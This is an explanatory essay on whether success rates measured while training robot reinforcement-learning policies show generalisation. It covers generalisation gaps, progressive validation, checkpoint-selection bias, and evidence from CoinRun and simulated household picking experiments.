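# Does success on training tasks show that a learned robot policy will generalise?

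## What a success count is, and what it is asked to prove

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. After each attempt, the machine receives a number (the reward) that reflects how well the attempt went, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Roboticists use the method for skills that are hard to program by hand, such as grasping a cup or unbuttoning a shirt. They mostly report the result as a success count, such as 95 successes in 100 attempts. Readers tend to take this count as a sign that the robot would also succeed with cups and rooms it has not encountered. Whether the count is evidence of this depends on how the 100 attempts were set up.

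### An arm and a cup

Suppose a robot arm is learning to pick up a cup. Its *policy* is the rule that turns camera and joint-sensor readings into movements, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. An *attempt* (an "episode" in the technical literature) starts with the cup on the table and ends when the gripper holds it in the air or the time runs out. The reward is 1 for a lifted cup and 0 for anything else. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most algorithms for this kind of learning share a cycle in which the robot observes the state of the world, applies an action that the policy chooses, then observes the next state and a reward. Every so often the algorithm uses this experience to change the network's weights, and each change is an *update*. If training works, the arm ends up lifting the cup nearly every time.

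A *situation* is everything fixed at the start of an attempt: which cup is used, where it stands, what else is on the table, the lamp overhead, the instruction, and the robot itself. If the engineers train with one white cup on one dark table under one lamp, and move the cup only within a patch the size of a dinner plate, the training situations are that setup with the cup at any point in the patch. A policy is *frozen* once training ends and the engineers stop changing its weights and any stored experience.

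Real experiments look much like this. In *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of robots that learn partly from human interventions, an arm must pick up a pen and drop it into a bowl. The pen starts each attempt in a random pose within a bounded region, the bowl stays put, and the reward is 1 when a trained classifier detects the pen in the bowl. The researchers then test the policy on 20 fixed pen positions. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) uses a similar task, in which an arm must put a mug on a plate. The mug starts somewhere in an 18 by 18 cm region, and a person at a keyboard labels the reward during training.

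The detailed rules of such tasks affect the count. The mug task counts an attempt as a success if the mug rests stably on the plate at any point, even if the arm later knocks it off. In the pen task, the arm has 200 steps and can often regrasp a pen it has failed to place, so one success may include several fumbles. Neither rule is wrong, but a score of 19 out of 20 would mean something different under a stricter one.

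### The two quantities

Behind the count stands a probability. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out in general form ("zero-shot" means that the policy gets no training in the situations of the test). They call the situation a "context", which stays the same within an attempt and may differ between attempts, and they average the total reward over contexts. Where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, given once per attempt, that average is simply a success rate, and two lines suffice:

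J(policy; D) = the expected success of the policy over situations drawn from distribution D

generalisation gap = J(policy; D_training) − J(policy; D_new)

If a robot arm with a frozen policy lifts the white cup it trained on in 95 of 100 attempts and unfamiliar cups in 60 of 100, the estimated gap for that policy is 35 percentage points. A success count taken over all of training does not cleanly estimate even the policy's success rate on the white cup, because the arm follows different policies at attempt 10 and attempt 1,000.

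The gap between training and test performance is easy to misread on its own. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that moves at random will probably have a gap of zero, since it fails everywhere alike. A gap can also be small because the new situations are easier than the old ones. They therefore recommend looking first at performance in the specific kind of situation that matters and using the gap as a supplement. The gap can still help a user choose between two algorithms when one has the higher test score and the other has the smaller gap. A user about to enter yet another setting might reasonably prefer the smaller gap, because performance there is less likely to differ from what training led them to expect.

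Most of the difficulty is in specifying D_new. The formula gives a different number for every choice of new situations, so the claim that a policy generalises is incomplete until someone specifies to what. Kirk and colleagues go further and argue that improving generalisation in some settings could harm it in others. In *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) says the field needs a commonly agreed standard for what the word means. She defines a generalisation test as running a trained policy while modifying some part of its environment.

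*RoboScape-R* (2025) evaluates policies with two very different tests. Its "in-domain" evaluation keeps the training environment and changes only the starting state. In its "out-of-domain" evaluation, a policy trained to put a lemon on a plate and a peach in a bowl must instead put the lemon in the bowl and the peach on the plate. A policy could score well on the first test and poorly on the second, and even the second uses only fruit and dishes that the policy has already handled.

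### Three choices inside one word

Evaluating a policy involves several decisions that people often make without noticing: whether the policy is still learning while someone scores it, whether the situations are new to it, and whether the score comes from the training reward or from an independent source, such as a human observer or a sensor that played no part in training. These choices can be combined in any way, and different combinations measure different things.

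| Policy | Situations | Score | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still learning | Training | Training reward | The training success count: how often a changing policy earns its reward |
| Frozen | Training | Training reward | How well the finished policy does what it practised |
| Frozen | Training | Independent | Whether practice produced the result people wanted, or only the reward |
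| Still learning | New | Training reward | Ability on arrival mixed with speed of adaptation |
| Frozen | New | Training reward | Generalisation, provided the reward is still accurate there |
| Frozen | New | Independent | Generalisation, without relying on the training reward |

Researchers have long frozen policies after training and tested them on the same task. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a set of Atari video games for testing learning systems, gave each learner 5,000 training episodes of a game and then 500 evaluation episodes with no learning. Robotics papers do much the same. *UniIntervene++* (2026) measures success after training, in three runs of 20 episodes for each task. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with a rival by how long each must train to reach a 100% success rate, and does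 not randomise the scene during evaluation. That is a sensible design for a paper about training speed, but the 100% describes the scene in which the arm practised and does not show that the arm would succeed in a different one.

In simulated games, researchers commonly test policies in new situations with the reward used in training. In Procgen, a suite of games with program-generated levels, the standard protocol is to train a policy on 200 fixed levels and then measure its return over the full range of levels. This works because the game computes the score correctly in every level. A robot's reward is often less reliable in new situations. If the reward comes from a classifier that learned to recognise "cup lifted" from pictures of one white cup, the classifier may fail on a blue cup, and so may the policy. A low score would not show which had failed.

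If the arm keeps learning with the blue cup, the result is hard to interpret for a different reason. Suppose it succeeds in 80 of the next 100 attempts, with the reward switched on throughout. Some of those successes reflect what it learned with the white cup and some reflect what it learned during the 100 attempts, but the total does not separate them.

*Reward-based evaluation*, the top row of the table, judges a system by the reward or successes it collects while that reward is still training it. In *reward-free evaluation*, the learner receives no reward during the test, and the score does not come from the training reward. Two rows fit this description, but only one includes new situations, so removing the reward is not enough to test generalisation. For example, if a human observer scores a frozen policy on the same white cup in the same place as in training, the test is reward-free,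 but success does not show whether the policy would work on other cups.

The term "reward-free" already has another meaning. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a framework in which the learner first explores its environment without a reward, then must compute near-optimal policies for whatever reward functions it receives. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, likewise call training "reward-free" when its objectives do not depend on any reward signal, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes experiments in which a "reward-free phase" comes before adaptation to a reward. In this work, the system first learns without a reward, and researchers introduce one when they test what it has learned. Reward-free evaluation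 reverses this order, using a reward to train the policy but not to test it. Results about exploration without reward do not bear on whether a success count on training tasks predicts performance elsewhere.

### The squirrel and the nut

*Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known case against inferring generalisation from training performance. It asks how anyone could establish that an artificial agent has grasped a common-sense concept, such as that of a container. A squirrel's skill at cracking nuts, they argue, gives little support to the claim that it understands nutshells as containers, because the skill could be innate, learned by trial and error, or both. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where "[p]erformance on the training tasks indicates very little." An agent's good performance on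 a trained task does not support the hypothesis that it has a general understanding of any aspect of the task.

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. For example, one robot arm might have learned to close its gripper around a white patch on a dark background, while another has learned to find a graspable rim of any colour. Both may succeed 95 times in 100 on the white cup, so that score gives no reason to think that an arm has learned to find rims rather than white patches. A test on a blue cup would distinguish them, because only the second arm should still succeed.

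Animal researchers use tests built on this principle. In a study of rooks that Shanahan and colleagues describe, a bird could get food out of a transparent tube by moving a stick in the right direction, but moving it the wrong way dropped the food into a trap. Once birds had learned the task, the experimenters gave them tubes with the same working parts in a different arrangement. A bird that had only learned to associate the tube's appearance with a movement should fail on the new tubes, but some birds succeeded within a few trials. Shanahan and colleagues want similar tests for artificial agents, and they would not count a success if the agent needed further training to solve the new task.

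Shanahan and colleagues hold that agents in simulated 3D worlds can, and often do, solve complex tasks by exploiting correlations between pixels. An extreme example of relying on surface regularities comes from the Atari games, which in their original emulator always start in the same state and respond to the same inputs in the same way. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested an algorithm called the Brute, which keeps a tree of the histories it has played and mostly follows the best one found so far. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, the deep-learning agent from DeepMind that had made the benchmark famous. The experimenters then repeated the training with a 25% chance at every step that the emulator would ignore the new input and repeat the previous one. The Brute dropped to 308 points, and DQN scored 3,123.

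Even without the disturbance, the Brute lost to DQN in three of the five games, so memorising does not always produce the higher score. Both sets of scores are also training scores. Making the training environment less predictable was enough to show the Brute's weakness, without a separate test. A training count is therefore more informative when the training situations vary more, because fewer shortcuts work in all of them, whereas very many work for a robot that always meets the same cup in the same place.

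The same pattern appears in current systems in a neighbouring field. *ICLWorld* (2026) tests agents that learn a task from a demonstration, without reinforcement learning. On 13 computer-use tasks, success after a video demonstration fell by 29.5 percentage points when agents were given a new instance of the task instead of the demonstrated one. Nearly all of the fall came from the weaker models, which dropped from 84.6% to 46.2%, while the strongest agents stayed above 85% in both conditions. An agent that scored about 85% on the demonstrated instance could therefore have learned the rule or copied the demonstration.

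I have two reservations about the argument. First, it concerns understanding, which demands more than success in a new place. The white-patch arm understands nothing about cups but will still do well in any canteen with white cups and dark tables, so a policy can generalise usefully from a shallow rule for as long as the cue persists. Second, as Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge, success in new situations does not prove understanding either. Keas, a species of New Zealand parrot, are very good at getting food out of unfamiliar objects, but they may be responding to cracks and seams that natural containers also have. The practical question for someone deciding whether to put a robot to work is narrower: how often will this frozen policy succeed in situations of this new kind? The argument applies equally to that question, because the white-patch arm and the rim-finder have the same training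 count and very different prospects with a blue cup.

Some researchers dispute that a test should come after learning has stopped. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends performance during training as the standard measure, on the view that an agent should perform well while it learns. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that a deployed system that still receives a reward should never stop learning.

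## Reading a success count taken during training

Robotics papers usually report training results as a curve of the success rate against attempts or hours, and as a final tally such as 100 out of 100. The curve and the tally can come from different policies and different attempts, so a reader has to check which ones each covers.

Two projects have trained real robot arms to near-perfect scores. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system in which a person watches the arm learn and takes over with a hand controller when it goes wrong. HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, including pushing a memory card into a motherboard and fitting a panel to a car dashboard, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) started with policies that imitated human demonstrations,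 then improved them with reinforcement learning. The resulting policies succeeded in all 1,000 attempts across eight tasks, including folding towels and pouring nuts from a cup.

### Which policy produced the successes?

HIL-SERL's curves show a running average over 20 episodes. If the policy changes between attempts, each point averages the results of as many as 20 policies, and perhaps none of them has the success rate shown. The average also lags behind changes in the policy. If a policy suddenly improves from 50% to 100%, a 20-episode average needs another 20 episodes to reach 100%.

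The lag is probably longer in RL-100's bowling task, in which an arm pushes a curling stone at six small pins. The success curve, a moving average, settles at 100% after about 190 episodes of the last training stage. Lei and colleagues list 213 episodes for that stage and report that the final 100 or more were all successes. If these figures count the same episodes, the unbroken run began by about episode 113, and the moving average took about 80 more episodes to reach 100%.

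In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pool their attempts to improve one shared policy, and different robots may be running different versions of it at any moment. A success rate for the whole fleet, even over a single hour, would therefore not measure the performance of any one version.

Training algorithms also tend to add random noise to the robot's actions so that it tries movements it would otherwise never make, and engineers usually switch the noise off afterwards. Lei and colleagues say that their bowling curve therefore understates the policy's performance, but they used it because frequent noise-free evaluation on physical hardware would have been impractical. *πRL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for fine-tuning large pretrained robot models in which a second network learns how much noise to add. The method discards that network when training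 ends, so the policy put into use differs slightly from the one that produced the training successes.

Noise usually lowers the success count, but it can also raise it. A random wobble may tip a peg into its hole where a noise-free policy would press against the rim until time ran out. The only way to tell whether noise raised or lowered the count is to run the noise-free policy on the same task.

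Final tallies can also combine results from different policies. RL-100's 1,000 successes come from separate policies for each task, in two versions. One version refines each action over ten steps and accounts for 450 successes, while a faster one-step copy accounts for 550. Of the 15 combinations of task and version tested, the team tried 13 of them 50 times each, and towel folding with the one-step version supplied 250 successes. The team left out a sixteenth combination for safety reasons, because the one-step version was sensitive to noise when removing squeezed oranges from a juicer. To judge how reliably the arm pours nuts, a reader needs the 50 attempts with the relevant version rather than the total of 1,000.

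### Which attempts went into the count?

The first thing to check is how much the starting conditions varied. In RL-100, the objects started each attempt at random places within marked areas. For pouring, the cup could stand anywhere in an area of 39 by 16 cm and the plate anywhere in one of 28 by 20 cm. The towel started crumpled, but the two corners that the arms had to grasp were always visible. The perfect success count therefore covers many positions of familiar objects. Success averaged about 90% when the team changed surfaces, shapes or contents.

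HIL-SERL's success counts also come from trials with randomised starts, with 100 trials for most tasks. In the memory card task, the card starts in the gripper, so the score does not include picking it up. The score for assembling a whole IKEA shelf is 10 out of 10, but each of the three policies used was allowed up to two attempts at its part, so some of the ten assemblies may have included a failed attempt.

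Someone or something must also put the objects back after each attempt. HIL-SERL used scripted robot motions for some resets and people for others. A tired operator may return an object to nearly the same spot each time, or put it somewhere easier after several failures, and the success rate will then rise even though the policy has not improved.

Testing on a fixed list of starting configurations prevents any method from benefiting from easier starts, but it can hide how much the scores depend on the list. *Res-HIL* (2026) tested policies at regular intervals during training on the same 50 starting configurations for each task, and used the same list for every method. Across three repetitions of training, the success rates at any point differed by at most 4 percentage points, or two attempts in 50. If the true rate were 80% and each test drew 50 new starts, chance alone would typically spread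 three results over about 10 points. Some of the agreement between repetitions may therefore come from the shared list, and it does not show how much the score would change with a different 50 starts.

A success count also needs a rule for abandoned attempts. Lei and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to attempts that ran out of time or that the operator stopped for safety. Leaving such attempts out would give a higher success rate for the same behaviour. The rule matters more when hardware often fails. In the 96-robot run of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average.

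Human help can distort a success curve more than any of the factors above. The HIL-SERL paper compares its method with HG-DAgger, an imitation method. In both, a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. The paper warns that these interventions frequently led to success during HG-DAgger training, so that policy's own success rate is probably lower than its curve suggests. The same caution applies to the early part of HIL-SERL's curve. By the end, the share of human-controlled steps had fallen to zero, so the final stretch shows what the policy could do unaided. Anyone reading such a curve should look for the matching curve of interventions.

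An average intervention rate is less helpful. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a final success rate of 82.5% over five tasks and an average intervention rate of 32.3%, against 58.0% and 47.1% for an earlier method. It defines the intervention rate as the share of the robot's steps that a person controlled. To interpret the 82.5%, readers need to know whether people intervened in the attempts it counts. Even a little help can be decisive. If a person takes over for 10 steps out of 200 to line up a plug with its socket, the intervention rate is only 5%, but the attempt might have failed without that help. *UniIntervene++*, which measures success after training, reports human-controlled steps separately.

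### Who judged the attempts?

HIL-SERL's reward comes from an image classifier. For each task, the team typically collected about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes. The classifiers generally exceeded 95% accuracy on evaluation images. The team gathered more examples where a classifier made mistakes.

A success on the training curve is an attempt that the classifier accepted. Training rewards whatever the classifier accepts, so the curve would also rise if the policy happened to find a way to get failed attempts accepted. Researchers can detect such errors by having a person score the same attempts.

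In RL-100, a person pressed a key to mark success in every task except pushing a T-shaped block into a slot. The reward for that task depended on how far the block was from its target, whether it was moving and how jerkily the arm moved. A curve of that reward would not show how often the policy succeeded, because a policy could collect more reward by moving smoothly without ever getting the block into the slot.

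Human judges also need exact rules. Bowling counted as a success only if all six pins fell. Pouring could still count if nuts bounced off the plate, but not if they spilled because of poor aim, and two observers might disagree about which had happened. A judge who is eager for the training to work is likely to count borderline cases as successes.

### Which checkpoint did the researchers report?

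A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the policy from one moment in training. Researchers often save several, test each, and report the best. Although this is a sensible way to choose a policy, it gives a poor estimate of how good that policy is.

Suppose a team saves ten checkpoints, and every one of them succeeds 80% of the time. The team tries each 20 times. The average checkpoint succeeds in 16 attempts, but some get lucky. Let F(k) be the probability that one checkpoint succeeds k times or fewer. All ten do so with probability F(k)¹⁰, if the attempts are independent, and the expected best score is

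E[best score] = 20 − [F(0)¹⁰ + F(1)¹⁰ + … + F(19)¹⁰] ≈ 18.5

The highest of the ten scores therefore averages about 93%, although no checkpoint has a true success rate above 80%. There is a 51% chance that at least one checkpoint scores 19 or 20 out of 20, and an 11% chance that at least one scores 20.

More attempts reduce the error. With 100 per checkpoint, the best score averages about 86%. The team can use fewer attempts by choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the first 20 and then running new attempts with that checkpoint alone. The new score will average 80%, because luck in the first round does not affect the new attempts. Alternatively, the team can commit before training starts to reporting the last checkpoint.

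Real checkpoints differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is often better than the rest. Its score will still be too high on average, because a checkpoint is more likely to get the top score when it has been lucky. The same happens when a team reports the best of several training runs or algorithm settings.

The peak of a training curve is especially likely to overstate a policy's success rate, because it is the highest of hundreds of points. If a policy's success rate stays at 80% for 500 attempts, the chance that it succeeds 20 times in a row at some point is better than two in three. A 20-episode running average would then reach 100%, even though the policy had learned nothing. A long plateau is better evidence than a peak. If the bowling policy in RL-100 had been only 80% reliable, a run of 100 successes would have been almost impossible.

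### When a training count is fair evidence

A success count taken during training estimates performance in new situations, provided that each attempt is made in a situation the policy has not yet trained on. This argument comes from *Beating the Holdout* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999), which describes the method, called *progressive validation*, for programs that learn to label examples. The program labels each new example, and the experimenter checks the answer before adding the example to the training data. For a robot, each situation corresponds to an example, and completing the task corresponds to labelling the example correctly.

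Let D be the distribution of situations that the robot will meet in use, and fix the number of attempts, T, in advance. Attempt t then goes as follows:

1. The previous attempts have determined the current policy, π_t, including any exploration noise.
2. The experimenter draws a situation from D, without regard to what happened before.
3. The robot runs π_t without help, and the experimenter records X_t, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
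4. The algorithm learns from the attempt and produces π_(t+1).

Since the new situation played no part in producing π_t, the policy has had no chance to adapt to it. Given everything that happened earlier, the expected score is simply the policy's success rate in deployment:

E[X_t | attempts 1 to t − 1] = J(π_t; D)

Averaging over all T attempts gives

E[(X_1 + … + X_T) / T] = E[(J(π_1; D) + … + J(π_T; D)) / T]

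The running average is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average success rate of the policies used. This means it is correct on average across training runs, though it may be too high or too low in any single run.

The size of that error is harder to work out because the attempts are not independent. A success at attempt 10 changes the policy at attempt 11. Blum and colleagues therefore analysed the differences X_t − J(π_t; D). Whatever has happened so far, the next difference has an expected value of zero, which is enough for Hoeffding's inequality to hold. The probability that the running average exceeds the policies' true average by more than ε is at most e^(−2Tε²). After 1,000 attempts, the chance of an overestimate of more than 5 percentage points is below 1%.

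Progressive validation uses data efficiently, since each attempt serves for both testing and training. In an experiment with artificial data, Blum and colleagues found that progressive validation with 15 examples gave a better predictor and a better estimate of its error than holding out a separate test set did with 19. This efficiency would be useful in robotics, where every attempt takes time and wears the hardware.

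Simulated games can meet the condition easily. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a game that generates levels from numbered seeds. One of their agents played a randomly seeded level in every episode and saw about two million different levels in training. The researchers call performance in this setting a "reasonable proxy" for generalisation, because the agent cannot overfit to any fixed set of levels. Agents trained on a fixed set overfit noticeably, even when the set had 16,000 levels.

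Cobbe and colleagues nevertheless prefer to compare algorithms using a fixed training set and a separate test. When training supplies endless new levels, an algorithm can have the better curve because it learns faster, and settings that speed up learning do not necessarily improve generalisation. This objection applies to choosing between algorithms and does not undermine the estimate of how often the policies succeeded.

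Physical training can violate the condition in several ways. HIL-SERL updates the policy while the robot is running, so the weights may change during an attempt. A failed attempt may leave a cable tangled for the next one. An engineer may stop training as soon as the average looks good, which is again checkpoint selection. Most often, though, the situations come from the laboratory bench rather than from D, so the estimate is unbiased only for success on the bench.

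### Why the average understates an improving policy

The estimate describes the average performance of all the policies used, but the user normally gets the last one. Blum and colleagues dealt with this by making the final product a mixture that picks one of the earlier predictors at random for each new case. This would be undesirable in a robot, because it would occasionally revert to its clumsy first policy.

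If a policy improves steadily from 0% to 90% over 1,000 attempts, its average success rate over all of training is about 45%. The last 100 attempts average between 85% and 86%, which is much closer to 90% but relies on fewer trials. As long as the policy never gets worse, the average cannot exceed the final policy's true success rate, except by chance. On fresh situations, a training count of 85% is then a cautious estimate.

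Policies sometimes get worse during training, for example when an update based on a few unusual attempts damages a skill that had been working. The average success rate then overstates how well the final policy performs, because it includes attempts by earlier, better policies. A short test of the frozen final policy would show whether this had happened.

### Sixteen layouts

Suppose a robot trains on 16 arrangements of cups and plates, practising each one 1,000 times. One policy memorises the 16 sequences of movements that work, and another learns to find the cup and move towards it. Like the white-patch arm and the rim-finder, the two policies end up with the same success rate in training, here 100%.

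The argument for progressive validation applies only to the first attempt at each arrangement, because after that the policy depends on earlier attempts at the same arrangement. The count then accurately estimates success over the 16 listed arrangements. Another 10,000 attempts would make the estimate more accurate, but no more informative about a seventeenth arrangement.

Randomising the start helps only with whatever the experimenters randomise. If they place one cup at 1,000 random points on one table, the robot's score is fair evidence about other positions in the same area, but for other cups or tables the sample size is one.

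### How many situations would be enough?

Suppose training could end with any of K policies, and the experimenter drew the N training situations independently from D. Let Ĵ(π) be the success rate of policy π across those N situations. For a single policy chosen before training, the probability that Ĵ(π) exceeds J(π; D) by more than ε is at most e^(−2Nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

Training picks the policy after the situations are known, however, and may pick the one that happens to suit them best. A guarantee must therefore cover all K policies at once. The chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, K × e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the K policies satisfies

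J(π; D) ≥ Ĵ(π) − √[(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)]

With about a million possible policies (K = 2²⁰) and δ = 5%, the bound guarantees a success rate of about 91% in deployment if the robot succeeds in all of 1,000 independently drawn situations. If it succeeds in all of 16, the bound guarantees only 27%.

N is the number of distinct situations, however many attempts the robot makes in each. Using the robot's 16,000 attempts as N instead of its 16 layouts would give a guarantee of almost 98%, and the memorising policy could fall far short of that. Repeated attempts are still useful when the robot succeeds in a layout only some of the time, because they measure how often it succeeds. They give a more exact value for Ĵ(π) but don't change the term under the square root.

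For real neural networks, the bound is far too pessimistic to certify that a policy will generalise. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16 million) possible settings, so the bound guarantees nothing until N passes about 5.5 million. Trained networks often generalise from far fewer situations, for reasons that the number of possible policies does not capture. Progressive validation avoids this problem by testing each policy on the next situation before the policy learns from it, so its guarantee does not depend on K.

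### What the count does establish

A high success count during training shows that the robot can learn the task with the given equipment, reward and human help. That help is an essential part of the result. In the HIL-SERL experiments, training without demonstrations or corrections gave a 0% success rate on all three tasks tested. With demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate was 48% on the memory card task, 0% on the dashboard task and 100% on flipping an object in a pan.

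A method that can learn each situation separately may still fail to find one policy for all of them. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved that, in the worst case, finding a policy that generalises may take an impractical amount of experience, even if the environments closely resemble one another, each is easy to solve and a single policy does well in all of them.

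Training records also show how much experience the result required. In RL-100, the average task required 126 human demonstrations and 975 robot attempts, which took about 14 hours to collect. HIL-SERL needed one hour for some tasks and six hours for fitting a timing belt. An engineer can use these figures to compare the data and training time two methods need, or to estimate how much of each retraining for a new product would require.

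A long run of unaided successes with a finished policy shows how reliable the robot is in the conditions where it practised, which include the individual machine. *Learning from Fleet Experience* updated its policy by imitating successful attempts, then ran its final tests on two robots that had supplied no training data. Success rates were between 93.3% and 99.2% over 120 trials per task, which supports using the policy on other robots of the same kind for the same five tasks. HIL-SERL's 100 trials may be enough evidence for a factory that inserts one model of memory card into one model of motherboard, held in the same fixture under the same lights.

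## What happened when trained policies were tested elsewhere

Researchers can easily test a trained policy on a new level, room or object in simulation, so most of the evidence below comes from simulated tests. In these tests, policies with almost the same training score have performed very differently. Some performed as well in new situations as in training, while others did worse than they had before training.

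### More training situations

Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a game with numbered levels in which a character runs past obstacles towards a coin at the far end, the only reward. They trained nine agents for 256 million time steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode. All nine then played unfamiliar levels without further learning. The team ran the experiment five times with each of two neural networks, a small three-layer one and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for six of the nine training sets.

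| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

As the number of training levels grows to 16,000, the small network does worse on those levels and better on new ones, probably because it can no longer memorise each level. Anyone choosing among the small-network agents by training score would pick the one that does worst on new levels. The deeper network's training score hardly changes, while its score on new levels rises from 66.6% to 98.3%.

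In a harder variant of the game, with coins scattered over platforms, agents trained on 400 levels and agents trained on 25,600 levels both averaged 12.2 points in training. On new levels, the agents trained on 400 levels averaged 5.7 points, and those trained on 25,600 averaged 12.2.

The number of training situations needed also depends on the task. With 16,000 training levels, the deeper network did almost as well on new CoinRun levels as on the ones it had trained on. In a maze game, a version of the same network with added memory solved 99.2% of its 16,000 training mazes but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap did not close until it trained on 128,000 mazes.

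All of these test levels were new, but they came from the same program as the training levels and contained the same kinds of obstacle in the same style. A robot in someone's home will also meet objects that were not in its training.

### From one picking task to 144

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) similarly varied the amount of training for a robot arm in simulated homes. The starting point was π0.5, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Before any reinforcement learning, π0.5 could pick up many household objects some of the time. Comparing the trained robot with this *base policy* shows whether practising some tasks makes it better or worse at others.

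A task in this study means picking up one kind of object, such as a ladle, in one scene. The researchers built training sets of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 144 tasks. The largest had 12 kinds of object in 12 scenes each. At the one-task size, they trained four separate policies, two on boxes and two on spatulas. The base policy succeeded in about 30% of attempts on every set, so the larger sets were no easier to begin with.

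Training usually took ten rounds. In each round, the robot made 20 attempts at every task with a frozen policy, and the algorithm then learned from the results. After the last round, the researchers gave each policy 32 attempts at every training task and every test task. Some test tasks put the training objects in unseen scenes. Others used six kinds of object that were not in any training set: atomisers, bowls, forks, knives, remote controls and wine bottles.

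The team compared three main ways of learning. *Filtered fine-tuning* keeps the successful attempts and trains the policy to imitate them. The other two methods train a *critic*, a second network that estimates how well the robot will do if it takes a given action. *Best-of-N* leaves the policy unchanged. At each decision, the policy proposes 32 short sequences of movements, and the robot carries out the one the critic rates highest. *OGPO* (off-policy generative policy optimisation) uses the critic during training to change the policy so that it produces movements the critic rates highly.

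On a single training task, OGPO's success rate was 53 percentage points higher than that of filtered fine-tuning, and best-of-N's was 26 points higher. Filtered fine-tuning improved on the base policy's 30%, so OGPO must have succeeded more than 80% of the time. This was slightly better than the policies trained on many tasks did on their own training sets.

Training on one task raised the policies' success on that task from 30% to more than 80%, but it left them worse than the base policy at picking up unseen objects. In unseen scenes, they improved little at best.

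Broad training reversed this for the two methods with a critic. The base policy succeeded about 30% of the time both in unseen scenes and with unseen objects. The two methods' gains over it reached 58 points in unseen scenes, for a success rate of roughly 88%, and 39 points with unseen objects, for roughly 68%. Filtered fine-tuning generalised much less well.

Part of the improvement could come from more practice rather than more varied tasks. The main experiment cannot separate the two effects, because each extra task also added 20 attempts per round. A single-task policy learned from 200 attempts. On the 144-task set, the methods with a critic learned from 43,200 attempts over 15 rounds.

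In a smaller experiment, Korniak and colleagues trained some policies on eight scenes with the same kind of object, a box, and others on eight kinds of object with one scene each. The policies trained in more scenes did 6.6 points better in unseen scenes, and those trained with more objects did 9.4 points better with unseen objects. Because both groups had the same number of attempts, the kind of variety must have mattered.

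Varying the objects in training helped more than varying the scenes. With OGPO, training on eight kinds of object raised success above the base policy's level in both tests, while training on 16 scenes with boxes barely raised it for unseen objects. A new scene mainly changes the camera image, but a new object often needs a different grip, and a policy trained only on boxes has not practised gripping a fork.

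The best-of-N results also show that the critic can generalise by itself, because the policy stays frozen and any gain must come from the critic's choice among the policy's proposals. The team then started training on new tasks with a critic from the 64-task set. It began well ahead of a critic trained from scratch, but lost its lead after one round of practice and then fell behind. Scoring both critics only at the end of training would have made the one from the 64-task set look worse, even though it generalised better at the start.

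### New scenes, new objects and new tasks

An average over unseen objects can hide large differences between them. When the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks, OGPO's success rate with atomisers rose from 42% to 58%, but its success rate with wine bottles rose only from 9% to 12%, far below the base policy's. Best-of-N's success rate with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%. Someone who needed a robot to handle wine bottles would have been better off with the untrained base policy than with OGPO, even though OGPO's average was much higher.

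Korniak and colleagues suggest that a policy improves on unseen objects that resemble its training objects. Results with bottles improved after training on the 144-task set, which added soap dispensers and salt and pepper shakers that are shaped a little like bottles. But the set also added other objects and more scenes, and the methods with a critic had five extra rounds of training, so the improvement could have other causes. A more direct test compared policies trained only on boxes with policies trained only on spatulas. Both methods with a critic did better with knives after training on spatulas, which need a similar grip. This supports the explanation, but the test covered only one pair of training objects and one test object.

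What the researchers held out of training could also change which version of a method looked better. They applied filtered fine-tuning to the 64-task set in two ways, adjusting either the whole network or only the part that produces movements. Adjusting the whole network gave success rates more than 12 points higher on both the training tasks and unseen scenes. With unseen objects, it did 10.6 points worse than the base policy, while adjusting only the movement part did 2.2 points worse.

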